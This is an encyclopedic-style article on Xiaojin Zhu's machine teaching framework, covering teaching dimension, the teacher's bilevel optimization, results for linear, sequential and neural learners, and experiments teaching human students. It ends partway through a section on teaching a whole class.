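# Xiaojin Zhu's machine teaching framework

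## What machine teaching is and how it inverts machine learning

Machine teaching is the problem of choosing training data for a learner when the teacher already knows what model the learner should end up with. In machine learning, by contrast, an algorithm starts with the data and works out a model from them. Xiaojin (Jerry) Zhu, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave the subject its present form in a series of papers from 2013 on. In *Machine Teaching*, Zhu (2015) called it an inverse problem to machine learning, in which the learning algorithm and the target model are fixed and the task is to find the best training set.

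A training set, D, is a collection of examples, such as emails that someone has marked as spam or not spam. A model is what a learner learns from those examples, such as a rule for sorting new emails. In practice, a model is usually a set of numbers, called parameters and commonly written θ. The learner, A, is the procedure that turns a training set into a model, so A(D) is the model that results from D. The learner can be software, or a person if someone can write down how that person learns.

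Averaging is about the simplest learner there is. Feed it the numbers 3 and 7 and it returns 5.

### Running a learner backwards

Suppose a teacher wants the averaging learner to return 5. The training sets (3, 7), (4, 6), (1, 5, 9) and 5 on its own all work. Because A maps many training sets to the same model, A⁻¹(θ*) is the set of all training sets that yield the target model θ*, and the teacher picks the best one. Best usually means smallest, which here is the single example 5. But a teacher might care more about which examples a student finds easy to absorb, and an attacker might care more about which ones nobody will notice.

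*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes machine teaching as a coding problem. The target model is a message, the learner is a fixed decoder, and the teacher has to find a training set that decodes to the message. The teacher needs to know the learning algorithm because the model that a training set produces depends on it. A standard learning algorithm processes a teaching set exactly as it would process a random sample.

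A⁻¹ is easy to work out by hand when the learner averages its data. Most learners worth teaching instead search for the parameters that best fit the data, and often there is no formula to invert. The teacher then has to try a candidate training set and see what model the learner produces. Trying every set is infeasible, because even a pool of 100 possible examples has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰.

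A⁻¹(θ*) can also be empty. If the averaging learner accepts only whole numbers, a teacher can make it return any fraction but never the square root of 2. A learner that draws only straight boundaries will not return a circle, whatever the data. In such cases, the teacher must settle for a learned model θ̂ close to θ*.

Zhu and colleagues explain that a teacher who already has θ* may still need to train the learner, because the teacher often has no way to write the model into it directly. A geologist who can sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic can't copy that ability into a student's head, and has to choose rock samples to show instead. An attacker who wants certain spam to get through somebody else's filter can't reset the filter's threshold, but can send it emails, which the filter will learn from if it keeps adapting to its mail.

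They add a case in which the teacher knows what the model should do but not what its parameters are. Someone who wants to automate the extraction of facts from web pages may know exactly which facts to extract, and have good examples, without being able to write the model that would find them. Outside such cases the objection is strong, because a teacher who has both the parameters and write access to the learner can just copy them over.

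### Three worked examples

In a simple example, items are numbers from 0 to 1, and those below a cut-off θ* are negative while the rest are positive. The learner can be any algorithm that makes no mistakes on its training data.

In passive learning, the ordinary kind, examples arrive at random. When n examples are spread over the interval, neighbours are about 1/n apart, and the cut-off could be anywhere between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. The error therefore shrinks like 1/n, and reducing it to 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 examples. In active learning, the learner chooses which items to ask about. The best strategy here is binary search, in which the learner asks about the midpoint, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats. Each question halves the uncertainty, so about 10 questions are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

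A teacher who knows the cut-off θ* needs only two examples. If the cut-off is 0.3, a negative example at 0.2995 and a positive one at 0.3005 limit the learner's error to 0.001. To reduce the error to one in a million, the passive learner needs around a million examples and the active learner about 20 questions, while the teacher still needs two examples. The captions to Zhu's 2015 talk, *Machine Teaching*, use the word "waits" for passive learning, "explores" for active learning and "guides" for teaching.

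The comparison is unequal because the teacher already knows the target model, while the other two methods have to get that knowledge from data. Someone had to acquire the teacher's knowledge earlier. The two examples show how little data it takes to pass on a model that someone already has.

The threshold example works for any learner that fits its data, but the next example depends on the details of the algorithm. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes of points with a flat boundary, which is a line in the plane and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. Among the boundaries that make no errors on the training data, the hard-margin version returns the one farthest from the nearest points on either side. If the training data is one negative point and one positive point, that boundary crosses the segment between them at its midpoint and at a right angle.

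So the teacher picks any spot on the boundary, draws a perpendicular through it, and places a negative point on one side and a positive point the same distance away on the other. To teach the vertical line x = 3 in the plane, the teacher can use (1, 2) and (5, 2), or (2.9, 40) and (3.1, 40). Infinitely many such pairs work, and two points are enough even in a thousand dimensions. A learner that merely fits the data could choose a tilted line from the same pair.

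Zhu's remaining example has no labels. The learner fits a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, to the points it receives by computing their sample mean and sample covariance (the variance, if there is only one dimension). If the target has mean 5 and variance 8, the only pair of points that teaches it is 3 and 7. Their mean is 5, and they deviate from it by −2 and +2, so the squared deviations add up to 8, and dividing by n − 1, which is 1, leaves 8. A single point at 5 was enough for the averaging learner, but it doesn't work here because one point gives no information about spread.

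In d dimensions, the teacher needs d + 1 points, placed at the corners of the d-dimensional version of a tetrahedron around the target mean and scaled to give the right covariance. In the plane, this shape is a triangle. If the target has variance 1 in every direction, the teacher can use an equilateral triangle with its corners 2/√3 (about 1.15) from the mean. Two points aren't enough in the plane because they lie on a line, so the learner would estimate zero variance at right angles to it. The same problem occurs with d points in d dimensions. A random sample only approaches the target as it grows.

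### Teaching dimension

The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest training set that makes a given learner acquire the target. The idea goes back to Shinohara and Miyano in 1991 and to *On the Complexity of Teaching*, a 1995 article in which Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns asked how many examples a helpful teacher must reveal to single out any one concept from a class of concepts.

Their theory assumes a learner that eliminates every hypothesis that disagrees with the data. The remaining hypotheses form the version space, and teaching succeeds when exactly one is left. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, illustrate this with the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and possible cut-offs from 1 to 11. To teach the cut-off 9, the teacher shows that 8 is negative and 9 is positive, and no single example would be enough. The cut-off 11 takes only one example, because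 showing that 10 is negative rules out every other cut-off. The teaching dimension of the whole class is the number of examples needed to teach its hardest member, which here is 2.

Teaching dimension can be compared with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how much data a learner needs when the examples are random. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the hypotheses in a class can label in every possible way. For hyperplanes in d dimensions it is d + 1, while the SVM's teaching dimension is 2. With 100 features, the VC dimension is 101 and the teaching dimension is still 2. The comparison is not exact, because VC dimension depends only on the class of hypotheses, while teaching dimension also changes with the learner.

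Teaching doesn't always take fewer examples than learning. Zhu and colleagues point out that teaching dimension can be arbitrarily smaller or larger than VC dimension. For example, suppose a prize is in one of N boxes or in none of them, with one hypothesis for each possibility. The VC dimension is 1, because no hypothesis puts prizes in two boxes at once. The teacher can show where a prize is with one example, by opening the right box. But to teach that there is no prize to a learner that only strikes out hypotheses inconsistent with the examples, the teacher has to open all N boxes.

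A person would need fewer examples, because a sensible student who is shown nothing concludes that there was nothing to show. Later variants, such as preference-based teaching dimension, build in this kind of reasoning. Teacher and learner share a ranking of the hypotheses, and the teacher only has to rule out those ranked above the target. If "there is no prize" ranks first, it needs no examples, while each of the others still needs one, so the hardest case drops from N examples to 1.

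This could let the teacher and learner cheat by agreeing, for example, that showing item 17 means hypothesis 17, whatever the item's label. The learner could then identify any target from one example by looking it up in a table. Zhu and colleagues noted in 2018 that the field had no generally accepted definition of collusion, though the preference-based variants meet the strictest standard in the literature for avoiding it.

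Zhu generalized the theory in another direction, to the learners that people actually use. In the classical theory, a cut-off on the continuous number line has an infinite teaching dimension. Infinitely many cut-offs fit between a negative and a positive example, however close together they are, so the version space never shrinks to one member. Yet an SVM learns the cut-off exactly from two points, because it always puts the cut-off midway between them. Liu and Zhu therefore include the learner in the definition of teaching dimension, which becomes the number of examples a particular algorithm needs to learn a particular target.

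The answers can be quite different from the classical ones, and none of those below depends directly on the number of dimensions. The ordinary SVM tolerates some errors and has a regularization weight λ that pulls its parameters toward zero. If its boundary has to pass through the origin, Liu and Zhu show that teaching it the exact parameters θ* takes λ‖θ*‖² examples, rounded up, where ‖θ*‖ is the length of the parameter vector. With λ = 0.5 and a length of 3, that makes 5. Each example can offset only a limited amount of the pull toward zero, so a stronger pull or a more distant target requires more examples. Teaching only the position of the boundary takes one example. Ridge regression, which predicts a number and penalizes the squared error, also needs only one when it has no offset term, since the teacher can make the number in the example as large as necessary.

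Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, had already extended the theory to Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it with every example, so it can handle noisy data and infinitely many hypotheses. The teacher weighs the learner's remaining error against the effort of teaching. Goldman and Kearns's teaching dimension is a special case with a finite list of equally likely hypotheses, noiseless examples and a small enough effort for each example. If each example takes more effort, the best plan may be not to teach at all.

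### The name and the 2015 agenda

Zhu presented an early version of this work, *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, at a 2012 workshop on machine learning for personalized education (Zhu, 2012). By 2013 the work was called "machine teaching". *Machine teaching research unites computer sciences, psychology* (University of Wisconsin-Madison, 2015) credits Zhu with coining the term.

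That claim is wrong about the phrase, though it may be right about the meaning. Markus Weimer had defended a doctoral thesis titled "Machine Teaching" at the Technical University of Darmstadt in September 2009. *Machine Teaching* (Weimer, 2010) used the term for software that learns from records of skilled work and then gives feedback to people still learning the skill. One test system estimated how an online community would rate a piece of writing. Both senses involve education, but Weimer's doesn't include the inverse problem of finding the data that produce a chosen model.

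A third meaning of machine teaching comes from Microsoft Research and is the easiest to confuse with Zhu's. *A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) defines machine teaching research as the effort to make people more productive at building models. The teacher is a human expert in some subject who need not understand the learning algorithm, whereas Zhu's teacher normally has to know it in detail. Simard and colleagues also want the algorithms to be interchangeable behind a common interface. Their teacher's target can change during teaching, while Zhu's θ* is fixed. For example, someone building a classifier for gardening web pages may first include botanical gardens and later exclude them. The two groups did work together, and the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Machine Teaching* project page lists joint papers from 2016. On the same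 page, Zhu gives a later definition of machine teaching as "the control of machine learning", with the model as the state of a system and the training data as the input that steers it.

The 2015 paper takes the form of a dialogue in questions and answers. Zhu presented it that January in Austin, Texas, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). As Wright (2015), in *Great Innovative Idea*, reported, it won the conference's Blue Sky Ideas track, a competition that the Computing Community Consortium sponsors for papers that open up new directions. The prize is for a vision, and the talk was candid about how much remained to be done. It closed with four open problems:

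- Optimization: solve the teacher's problem for any learner. Zhu had tractable solutions for several common ones, including linear regression and SVMs, but the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody has a fast method that works in every case.
- Theory: extend teaching dimension beyond the learner that Goldman and Kearns assumed. Liu and Zhu's results followed in December of the same year.
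- Cognitive science and education: find out what A is when the learner is a person, and try the method on real lessons.
- Computer security: work out what an attacker can do by poisoning a system's training data.

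## The teacher's optimization problem and how it is solved

In the general form of the problem, the teacher adds up how badly a lesson works and how much it costs, and looks for the training set with the lowest total. Zhu and colleagues write it as:

minimize TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D), subject to θ̂ = A(D)

Teaching risk measures how far the learned model θ̂ falls short of what the teacher wants, for example as the squared distance between θ̂ and θ*. Teaching cost is often just the number of training examples, but it could also measure the mental effort that each example demands of a student. The weight η sets how much extra risk the teacher will accept to reduce the teaching cost by one unit.

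The teacher's problem is a bilevel optimization problem because one of its constraints contains a second optimization problem. The lower level is ordinary machine learning, in which the learner fits its parameters θ to a given training set D, usually with a penalty λ‖θ‖² on large parameters. At the upper level, the teacher searches over D.

A teacher who doesn't know the target parameters θ* can define the risk as the model's error on a set of test questions.

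A teacher with no natural way to weigh risk against teaching cost can limit one and minimize the other. One version of the problem looks for the training set with the lowest cost whose risk stays within a limit ε, and the other looks for the training set with the lowest risk whose cost stays within a limit B. Teaching dimension is a case of the first version. The cost is the number of examples, A(D) is the set of hypotheses consistent with D, and the risk is zero if only θ* remains in that set and infinite otherwise.

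### Ridge regression with one example

Suppose the learner predicts y as θx. Given one example (x, y), ridge regression picks the θ that minimizes (θx − y)² + λθ². Setting the derivative to zero gives θ̂ = xy/(x² + λ).

Let the target be θ* = 2, with x = 1 and λ = 1. The true label is 2, but a learner given the example (1, 2) estimates 1, because the penalty halves the estimate. To get 2, the teacher has to label the example 4. If the risk is the squared error and each example adds η to the objective, the objective for this lesson is η. A learner with no data returns 0, which has a risk of 4, so teaching lowers the objective only if η is below 4.

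The label 4 is false, since the target model would give 2. Zhu and colleagues call a teacher who may attach any label to an example a lying teacher, and one who has to use the target's own labels an honest teacher. They note that lying may raise ethical questions in education. If x has to be 1, an honest teacher can only repeat the example, and n copies of (1, 2) bring the learner to 2n/(n + 1). At η = 0.5, the total is 1.5 for one copy, 1.44 for two and 1.75 for three. The honest teacher therefore stops at two copies, with the learner at 4/3, while the lying teacher reaches the target with a total of 0.5. If larger inputs are allowed, the honest example (10, 20) brings the learner to 1.98, because the input is large enough to make the effect of λ small.

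All of this assumes that the teacher knows λ. If λ is actually 3 instead of 1, the learner gets 1 from the lesson (1, 4), which is half the target. A larger input again reduces the error. At x = 10, the exact lesson for λ = 1 has the label 20.2, and a learner with λ = 3 gets 1.96 from it.

Zhu and colleagues point out that when λ is uncertain, no finite training set is sure to teach θ* exactly, but the teacher can question the learner while teaching. After giving the example (1, 4), the teacher asks for a prediction at x = 1. The learner answers 1, from which the teacher infers that λ is 3. The teacher then gives a second example, (1, 6), which changes the learner's estimate to 2. If the answers are noisy, the teacher needs more of them.

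### Why the problem is hard

The closed-form solution for ridge regression eliminated the lower-level problem, but most learners have no such solution. The choice of examples is also discrete, so there may be no small change that slightly improves a lesson.

Zhu and colleagues note that even simple teaching problems include two classic NP-hard ones, set cover and subset sum. Set cover arises when the learner eliminates hypotheses, because each example rules out some of the wrong ones and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule them all out. Subset sum arises with the averaging learner when the teacher has to choose from a fixed pool. Suppose the pool is 1, 3, 4, 8, 12 and the target is 5. Subtracting 5 from each number leaves −4, −2, −1, 3, 7, and the teacher needs a selection that adds up to zero. −2, −1 and 3 do, so the teacher can use 3, 4 and 8 as the lesson.

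The problem is hard in general, but some cases have closed-form solutions, and standard solvers for mixed discrete and continuous problems can handle some small teaching sets. In problems like set cover, where an example eliminates fewer hypotheses the more examples the teacher has already chosen, picking the most useful example at each step produces a teaching set provably close to the best one.

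### Following the gradient through the learner

For a large family of learners, the teacher can improve a training set gradually. Mei and Zhu (2015) developed the method for attackers in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, but it works the same way for any teacher. The method relies on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations and inequalities that hold at the minimum of a well-behaved constrained problem. Without constraints, they reduce to the condition that the gradient is zero.

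1. Replace the learner's minimization with its KKT conditions. If the learner's objective is convex (bowl-shaped), any θ that meets the conditions is a minimum, so the two levels become one problem with extra constraints. For ridge regression, the condition is (x² + λ)θ − xy = 0.
2. Work out how the learned model changes when the data change. Write the equations among the conditions as f(D, θ) = 0. The implicit function theorem then gives the derivative of θ with respect to D as −(∂f/∂θ)⁻¹(∂f/∂D), even when there is no formula for θ itself. In the ridge example, the derivative with respect to the label is x/(x² + λ), or ½. If the learner has constraints of its own, f also includes their multipliers.
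3. Use the chain rule to get the gradient of the teacher's objective, and move the data a step downhill. If the step leads outside the permitted data, project back to the nearest permitted point.
4. Retrain the learner on the new data and return to step 2.

Training on the honest example (1, 2) gives θ = 1. The derivative of the squared error with respect to θ is −2, and multiplying by ½ gives −1, so a step of size 1 raises the label to 3. Retraining gives θ = 1.5. The next labels are 3.5 and 3.75, and the sequence converges to 4. If labels above 3 were forbidden, the projection would keep the label at 3 and θ would stay at 1.5.

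The method requires data that can vary continuously, such as numerical features or real-valued labels. Mei and Zhu left discrete changes, such as flipping a label from spam to not spam, to future work. The learner's objective has to be convex and regular, and the matrix in step 2 has to be invertible. The teacher must also know the learning algorithm completely, which they call a strong assumption. Even when these conditions hold, the gradient only moves existing examples and doesn't determine how many there should be. The teacher's objective may not be convex, so the search can stop at a lesson that is only locally optimal.

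For discrete inputs, *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) resorts to a heuristic search that uses gradients only to suggest which features to change.

### Exact answers for linear learners

The KKT conditions can also give exact results analytically, and Liu and Zhu used them to derive the teaching dimensions of linear learners. At the target, the pull of the examples must balance the penalty. This requirement sets a minimum number of examples, and constructing a training set of that size that teaches the target shows that the minimum is achievable. The table gives their results, where an offset is a constant that the learner adds to its prediction.

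| Learner | Exact parameters, no offset | Exact parameters, with offset | Boundary only, no offset | Boundary only, with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 2 | n/a | n/a |
| SVM | λ‖θ*‖², rounded up | the same or one more | 1 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | λ‖θ*‖²/0.2785, rounded up | the same or one more | 1 | 2 |

If there is an offset, ‖θ*‖ does not include it. The "one more" is there because Liu and Zhu's best construction uses at most one example more than their lower bound. They suspect this gap is a technicality.

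Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of each class, needs about 3.6 times as many examples as the SVM. With λ = 0.5 and parameters of length 3, it needs 17 examples and the SVM needs 5. An example has little pull if it is near the boundary, because its input is small in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, or far from it, because the learner already classifies it confidently. The most effective example lies in between and has a pull of 0.2785, compared with 1 for the SVM.

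Teaching only the boundary takes far fewer examples because multiplying all the parameters by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary. The teacher can therefore aim for a scaled-down copy of θ*, small enough that one example (or two, if the model has an offset) balances the penalty.

These optimal lessons look strange. For an SVM without an offset, the lesson repeats the same example, and a teacher who wants varied examples must add a constraint that requires them. For ridge regression, the input is a scaled copy of θ*, so the teacher appears to be giving the learner the answer.

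Zhu's formulation treats the learner's algorithm A as fixed, so the teacher and learner cannot collude by designing A together, for example by agreeing that item 17 stands for hypothesis 17.

A common test for collusion is to add more correct examples to the lesson and see whether the learner still arrives at the target. A code based on one item fails this test because the learner can no longer tell which item carries the message. The ridge lesson passes because correct examples do not move a learner that is already at θ*, so (1, 4) and (1, 2) together still teach 2.

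### Learners that train step by step

The learners discussed so far take their training set all at once. Many others, including most neural networks, update their parameters after each example or small batch, so the teacher has to choose a sequence of examples.

The perceptron, an early algorithm of this kind, changes its weights only when it misclassifies an example, and then moves them along that example's input. Zhang, Ohannessian and colleagues proved in *Optimal Teaching for Online Perceptrons* that one example is enough if the teacher knows the starting weights and the step size. The teacher picks a correctly labelled example that the perceptron misclassifies and that moves the weights exactly onto the target direction. If the teacher knows only a limit on the length of the starting weights, three examples can bring the weights as close to the target direction as the teacher likes,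 provided the teacher can observe whether each example caused an update, but greater accuracy requires larger inputs.

In Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, the learner uses stochastic gradient descent, which moves the parameters a small step to reduce the error on the latest example. An all-knowing teacher sees the current parameters and picks the example that will bring them closest to the target. The squared distance to the target changes by

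(step size)² × difficulty − 2 × step size × usefulness

An example's difficulty is the squared length of the gradient it produces, and its usefulness measures how well that gradient lines up with the remaining error. The teacher favours easy examples early on, when gradients are large, and harder ones later.

The teacher is never slower than random examples if, of any two learners, the one closer to the target would still be closer after each received its best next example. With enough freedom to construct examples and a suitable loss function, the number of examples grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the remaining error. Reducing the error from 0.001 to 0.000001 then roughly doubles the number of examples. These results cover linear models with convex losses.

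A greedy teacher, which picks the best next example at each step, doesn't produce the shortest lesson. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) uses control theory to look for the shortest sequence of examples that takes a least-squares learner with two parameters from one model to another. From (0, 1) to (2, 0), the sequence it found took 148 steps, while the greedy teacher's took 233. From (0, 8) to (16, 0), the counts were 346 and 10,581. The greedy teacher makes rapid progress at first, but it leads the learner to a point where each permitted example can move it only slightly toward the target.

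Control theory also simplifies the search, because in the limit of very small steps, some optimal path always lies in a single plane, however many parameters the model has. But slower paths can also pass the standard test for an optimal path, the Pontryagin maximum principle. For one teaching task, Lessard and colleagues found two paths of different lengths that pass it. They also fix their sequences of examples in advance, so small numerical errors build up and the learner deviates from the planned path. Correcting for this requires a rule for choosing examples based on the learner's current state, and finding that rule takes much more computation.

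### When the teacher only partly knows the learner

At one extreme, the teacher knows nothing about the algorithm and can only submit a training set, observe the risk and try another. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2018) study an intermediate case in *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, where the teacher knows the type of learner but can't see its parameters, and teacher and learner represent the same examples with different features. The teacher therefore gives the learner exams and uses the answers to build a virtual copy of it.

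If the learner answers with numbers, as in regression, a teacher that uses d features can recover its copy of the learner exactly from d well-chosen questions. If the learner answers only with class labels, the copy is approximate, and the teacher also needs to know the overall size of the learner's weights. With an approximate copy, teaching is still guaranteed to be fast if the teacher can make up examples, but not if it can only rescale examples from a fixed pool.

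Some of a teacher's mistakes about the learner matter far more than others. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, consider a learner that gives every hypothesis a starting score and cuts that score by a fixed fraction, the learning rate, whenever an example contradicts the hypothesis. If the teacher's estimates of the starting scores are off by up to 20% in either direction, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times the intended limit.

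The learning rate has no such protection. No matter how slightly the teacher misjudges it, there is some task on which the learner still gets at least half the answers wrong. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 and the teacher assumes 0.9. After three examples contradict a wrong hypothesis, the teacher calculates that the hypothesis has 0.1% of its score left, when it has 12.5%, so the teacher may stop too soon. A teacher who underestimates the rate uses too many examples.

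Devidze and colleagues simulated the problem with 160 images of moths and butterflies and 67 hypotheses, and found the same pattern. Stopping at the wrong time caused most of the damage, so they suggest checking the learner's actual progress before ending the lesson. Missing labels and small errors in the features did much less harm, though the researchers' guarantees for these cases assume reasonably smooth data.

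### Neural networks and language models

Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity condition. Many different parameter settings can meet a network's KKT conditions, and which one it reaches depends on where training starts and the order of the data. A teacher can still follow gradients, but the KKT conditions no longer determine which model the network will learn.

*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) applies machine teaching to attention-based networks, the type used in language models, and includes experiments on language and image models. In nonparametric teaching, the target is a function, meaning the outputs the model should give, rather than particular parameter values. The analysis uses a neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Liu and Zhu's counts of the examples needed to teach exact parameters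 don't apply here, because there is no target parameter θ*.

A language model can also learn from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. Unlike the classical learner, it may settle on a rule that the examples contradict. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, include such mistakes in the theory. Given an estimate of how often the learner errs, the teacher looks for a set that will, with high probability, lead it to an approximately correct hypothesis. This guarantee is weaker than exact teaching, but finding the best set still takes a lot of computation, and the running time of their algorithms rises steeply with the size of the teaching set. To illustrate the growth in possible sets, a pool of 100 examples has 161,700 subsets of size 3 and about 17 trillion of size 10.

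## Teaching human students

When the learner is a person, the learning algorithm A is a cognitive model that predicts what the person will learn from given examples. The target model is an educational goal, such as sorting rocks correctly, and the solution to the teacher's optimization problem is a lesson. The teaching risk is usually the error rate on a test.

No cognitive model is exact, and Zhu said in the 2015 talk that a "good enough" model of the student is fine. That year, Timothy Rogers, a cognitive psychologist who works with Zhu, told the University of Wisconsin-Madison that the model has to make concrete, quantitative predictions about the learner's behaviour. The claim that students learn best from clear examples wouldn't qualify, because a teacher can't use it to work out which of two lessons will produce fewer errors. Rogers's condition sounds stricter, but it is compatible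 with Zhu's position, because a model can get a lot wrong about a student and still correctly predict which lesson is better.

### A lesson for a limited memory

*Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (Patil, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) reports the main test. Participants learned to sort horizontal lines into two categories by length, with the boundary at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Category membership was partly random, so even someone who knew the boundary exactly would be right only 78.4% of the time.

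The cognitive model assumes that people remember examples and compare each new line with them. A remembered example at distance d adds e^(−cd) to the support for its category, so similar examples count for more. If S_long and S_short are the two totals, the probability that the learner answers "long" is

(b + S_long)^γ / [(b + S_long)^γ + (b + S_short)^γ]

The constant b stands for irrelevant memories, and γ for memory capacity. A learner with a high γ almost always picks the category with more support. A low γ makes the answers noisy, as if the learner had recalled only a few examples. Patil and colleagues fitted the model to people's answers in an earlier experiment, which gave b = 5.07, c = 2.96 and γ = 4.80. For comparison, they made an "unlimited" learner by multiplying γ by ten.

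Patil and colleagues then computed the best lesson of 20 examples for each learner. The limited learner's best lesson has two tight clumps far from the boundary, with ten short lines at 0.12 to 0.14 and ten long ones at 0.86 to 0.88. For the unlimited learner, only the innermost pair matters, so many lessons tie for best. They chose two of these, one with clumps close to the boundary, at about 0.435 and 0.565, and one with lines spaced evenly outward.

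A line at 0.9 is clearly long. By the formula, the limited learner answers "long" 98% of the time after the far clumps. After the near clumps, it does so only about 67% of the time, because all the lines it remembers are about equally different from the new one. The unlimited learner is almost always right after either lesson.

Patil and colleagues recruited 600 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person one of the three lessons or 20 randomly drawn examples. Each person completed 20 training trials with feedback, then 60 test trials without it. In his talk, Zhu reported a test accuracy of 72.5% for people taught with the far clumps and 69.8% for those given random examples, a statistically significant difference.

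A gap of 2.7 points is one or two more correct answers out of 60. The model had predicted a much larger gap, 75.5% against 66.8%. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference that published the study, wrote that the teacher beat random examples "but not by much", and that random examples were a weak baseline. The random examples also had partly random labels, so some were misleading, while every label in the computed lessons matched the boundary. The evenly spaced lesson did about as well as the far clumps, so the experiment doesn't show that a teacher needs to compute exact positions. It also doesn't show how long the learning lasts, or whether the results apply to material with more than one relevant feature.

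The near clumps are better evidence for the limited-capacity model. This lesson resembles the boundary pair that teaching dimension recommends, and its labels were clean. Yet people did significantly worse with it than with random examples. 97% of participants could pick the longer of the lines at 0.435 and 0.565, so poor eyesight wasn't the reason. The limited-capacity model had predicted this failure, whereas the unlimited one had ranked the near clumps among the best lessons.

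### How capable a student to assume

Some researchers object that limited-capacity models underestimate students, because people tend to learn at least as well as machine learning algorithms when examples are few. On this view, the teacher should assume that the student always finds the rule that best fits the examples so far. Such a student will eventually reach the right rule, so the teacher can only affect how quickly this happens. To speed it up, the teacher should keep choosing the examples that the student's current rule gets most wrong. MTurk workers learning to classify images have done better with lessons built this way than with earlier methods.

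The objection assumes that students are making their best effort, and it does not easily explain the near clumps, which would show an ideal student almost exactly where the boundary is. But someone judging isolated lines has to remember lengths, while someone sorting photographs may struggle more to work out which features matter, and hard examples could help with that.

Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues, in *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars*, used another model based on remembered examples to search for the best way to teach rock types. As the model predicted, people classified new rocks better after seeing a broad range of examples from each category than after concentrated practice on a few. Other results departed systematically from the predictions. So the best training examples under a memory-based model aren't always tightly clustered, and a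 model that predicts well on one task needs to be tested again on a new one.

More recent work uses richer models of perception. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2025) selects and enhances the pictures people learn from, using neural networks that categorize images similarly to human vision.

### Chemistry practice

Sen, Patel and colleagues (2018) turned to real teaching material in *Machine Beats Human at Sequencing Visuals for Perceptual-Fluency Practice*. Chemists draw the same molecule in several ways. A Lewis structure shows atoms as letters and electrons as dots, and a space-filling model shows atoms as coloured spheres. Perceptual fluency is the ability to see at a glance whether two such pictures show the same molecule. Students practise it by answering many quick yes-or-no questions, and the order of the questions matters.

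The cognitive model was a small neural network that received 27 features of the Lewis structure and 24 of the space-filling model. To imitate human memory, it reviewed the two previous problems along with each new one. Sen and colleagues tuned it until its average test error came close to that of chemistry undergraduates in a pilot study with 47 participants. This is a loose fit, because a network can match the students' average error without making the same mistakes as any individual student.

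The search for a lesson started from a sequence of 60 problems that an expert on perceptual learning had written. The program picked one problem, tried 500 replacements, retrained the network on each altered sequence and kept the best. It repeated this until it found no improvement or ran out of time.

Sen and colleagues compared the resulting sequence with the expert's original and with random problems. They recruited 368 people on MTurk and kept the 325 who passed simple attention checks. Each took a 20-question pretest, worked through the 60 training problems with feedback, and then took a 40-question posttest on molecules that hadn't appeared in training.

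| Training sequence | People | Pretest | During training | Posttest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 69.5% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Expert | 117 | 71.3% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| Random | 108 | 69.4% | 70.3% | 71.1% |

Students taught with the machine's sequence scored significantly higher on the posttest than those given the expert's sequence or random problems. But the expert's sequence was a weak benchmark, because it raised scores by only 0.4 points over the pretest, less than random problems did. *Machine Beats Human* and *For Teaching Perceptual Fluency, Machines Beat Human Experts* (Sen, Patel and colleagues, 2018) report the same experiment, with the same participants and statistics, so they count as one result.

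People made the most mistakes while training on the machine's sequence. Sen and colleagues interpret this as a "desirable difficulty", practice that lowers performance at first but improves long-term learning. The posttest came right after training, so it didn't test the long-term benefit. The pattern was reversed with the lines, where the far clumps gave the highest accuracy during training (89.9%), so neither easy nor hard practice is best in general.

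Rau, Sen and Zhu (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Overcome the Expert Blind Spot*, repeated the comparison between machine and expert as homework in an undergraduate chemistry course. They scored the 38 students on speed as well as accuracy. The machine's sequence produced larger gains overall and worked better for students with less prior knowledge, but those with more did better with the expert's sequence.

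Rau and colleagues suggest that experts overlook what beginners can't yet see. The machine's sequence included problems that students could solve by counting atoms or by knowing which colour stands for which element, and the expert's sequence didn't focus on either. The expert also often kept one picture the same from one problem to the next, which helps only if the student remembers it. The researchers arrived at these explanations by inspecting the sequences afterwards. The study had 38 students, so the dependence on prior knowledge needs replication. It also didn't test whether greater fluency helped students learn chemistry.

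Zhu also worked on a reading curriculum in *Enhancing generalization through an optimized sequential curriculum*. The learners were neural network models that turn spelling into sound.

### One lesson for a whole class

If beginners and advanced students need different lessons, a teacher who has to give everyone the same one must compromise. In *No Learner Left Behind*, Zhu, Liu and Lopes (2017) look for the smallest lesson that keeps the worst student's error within a set limit.

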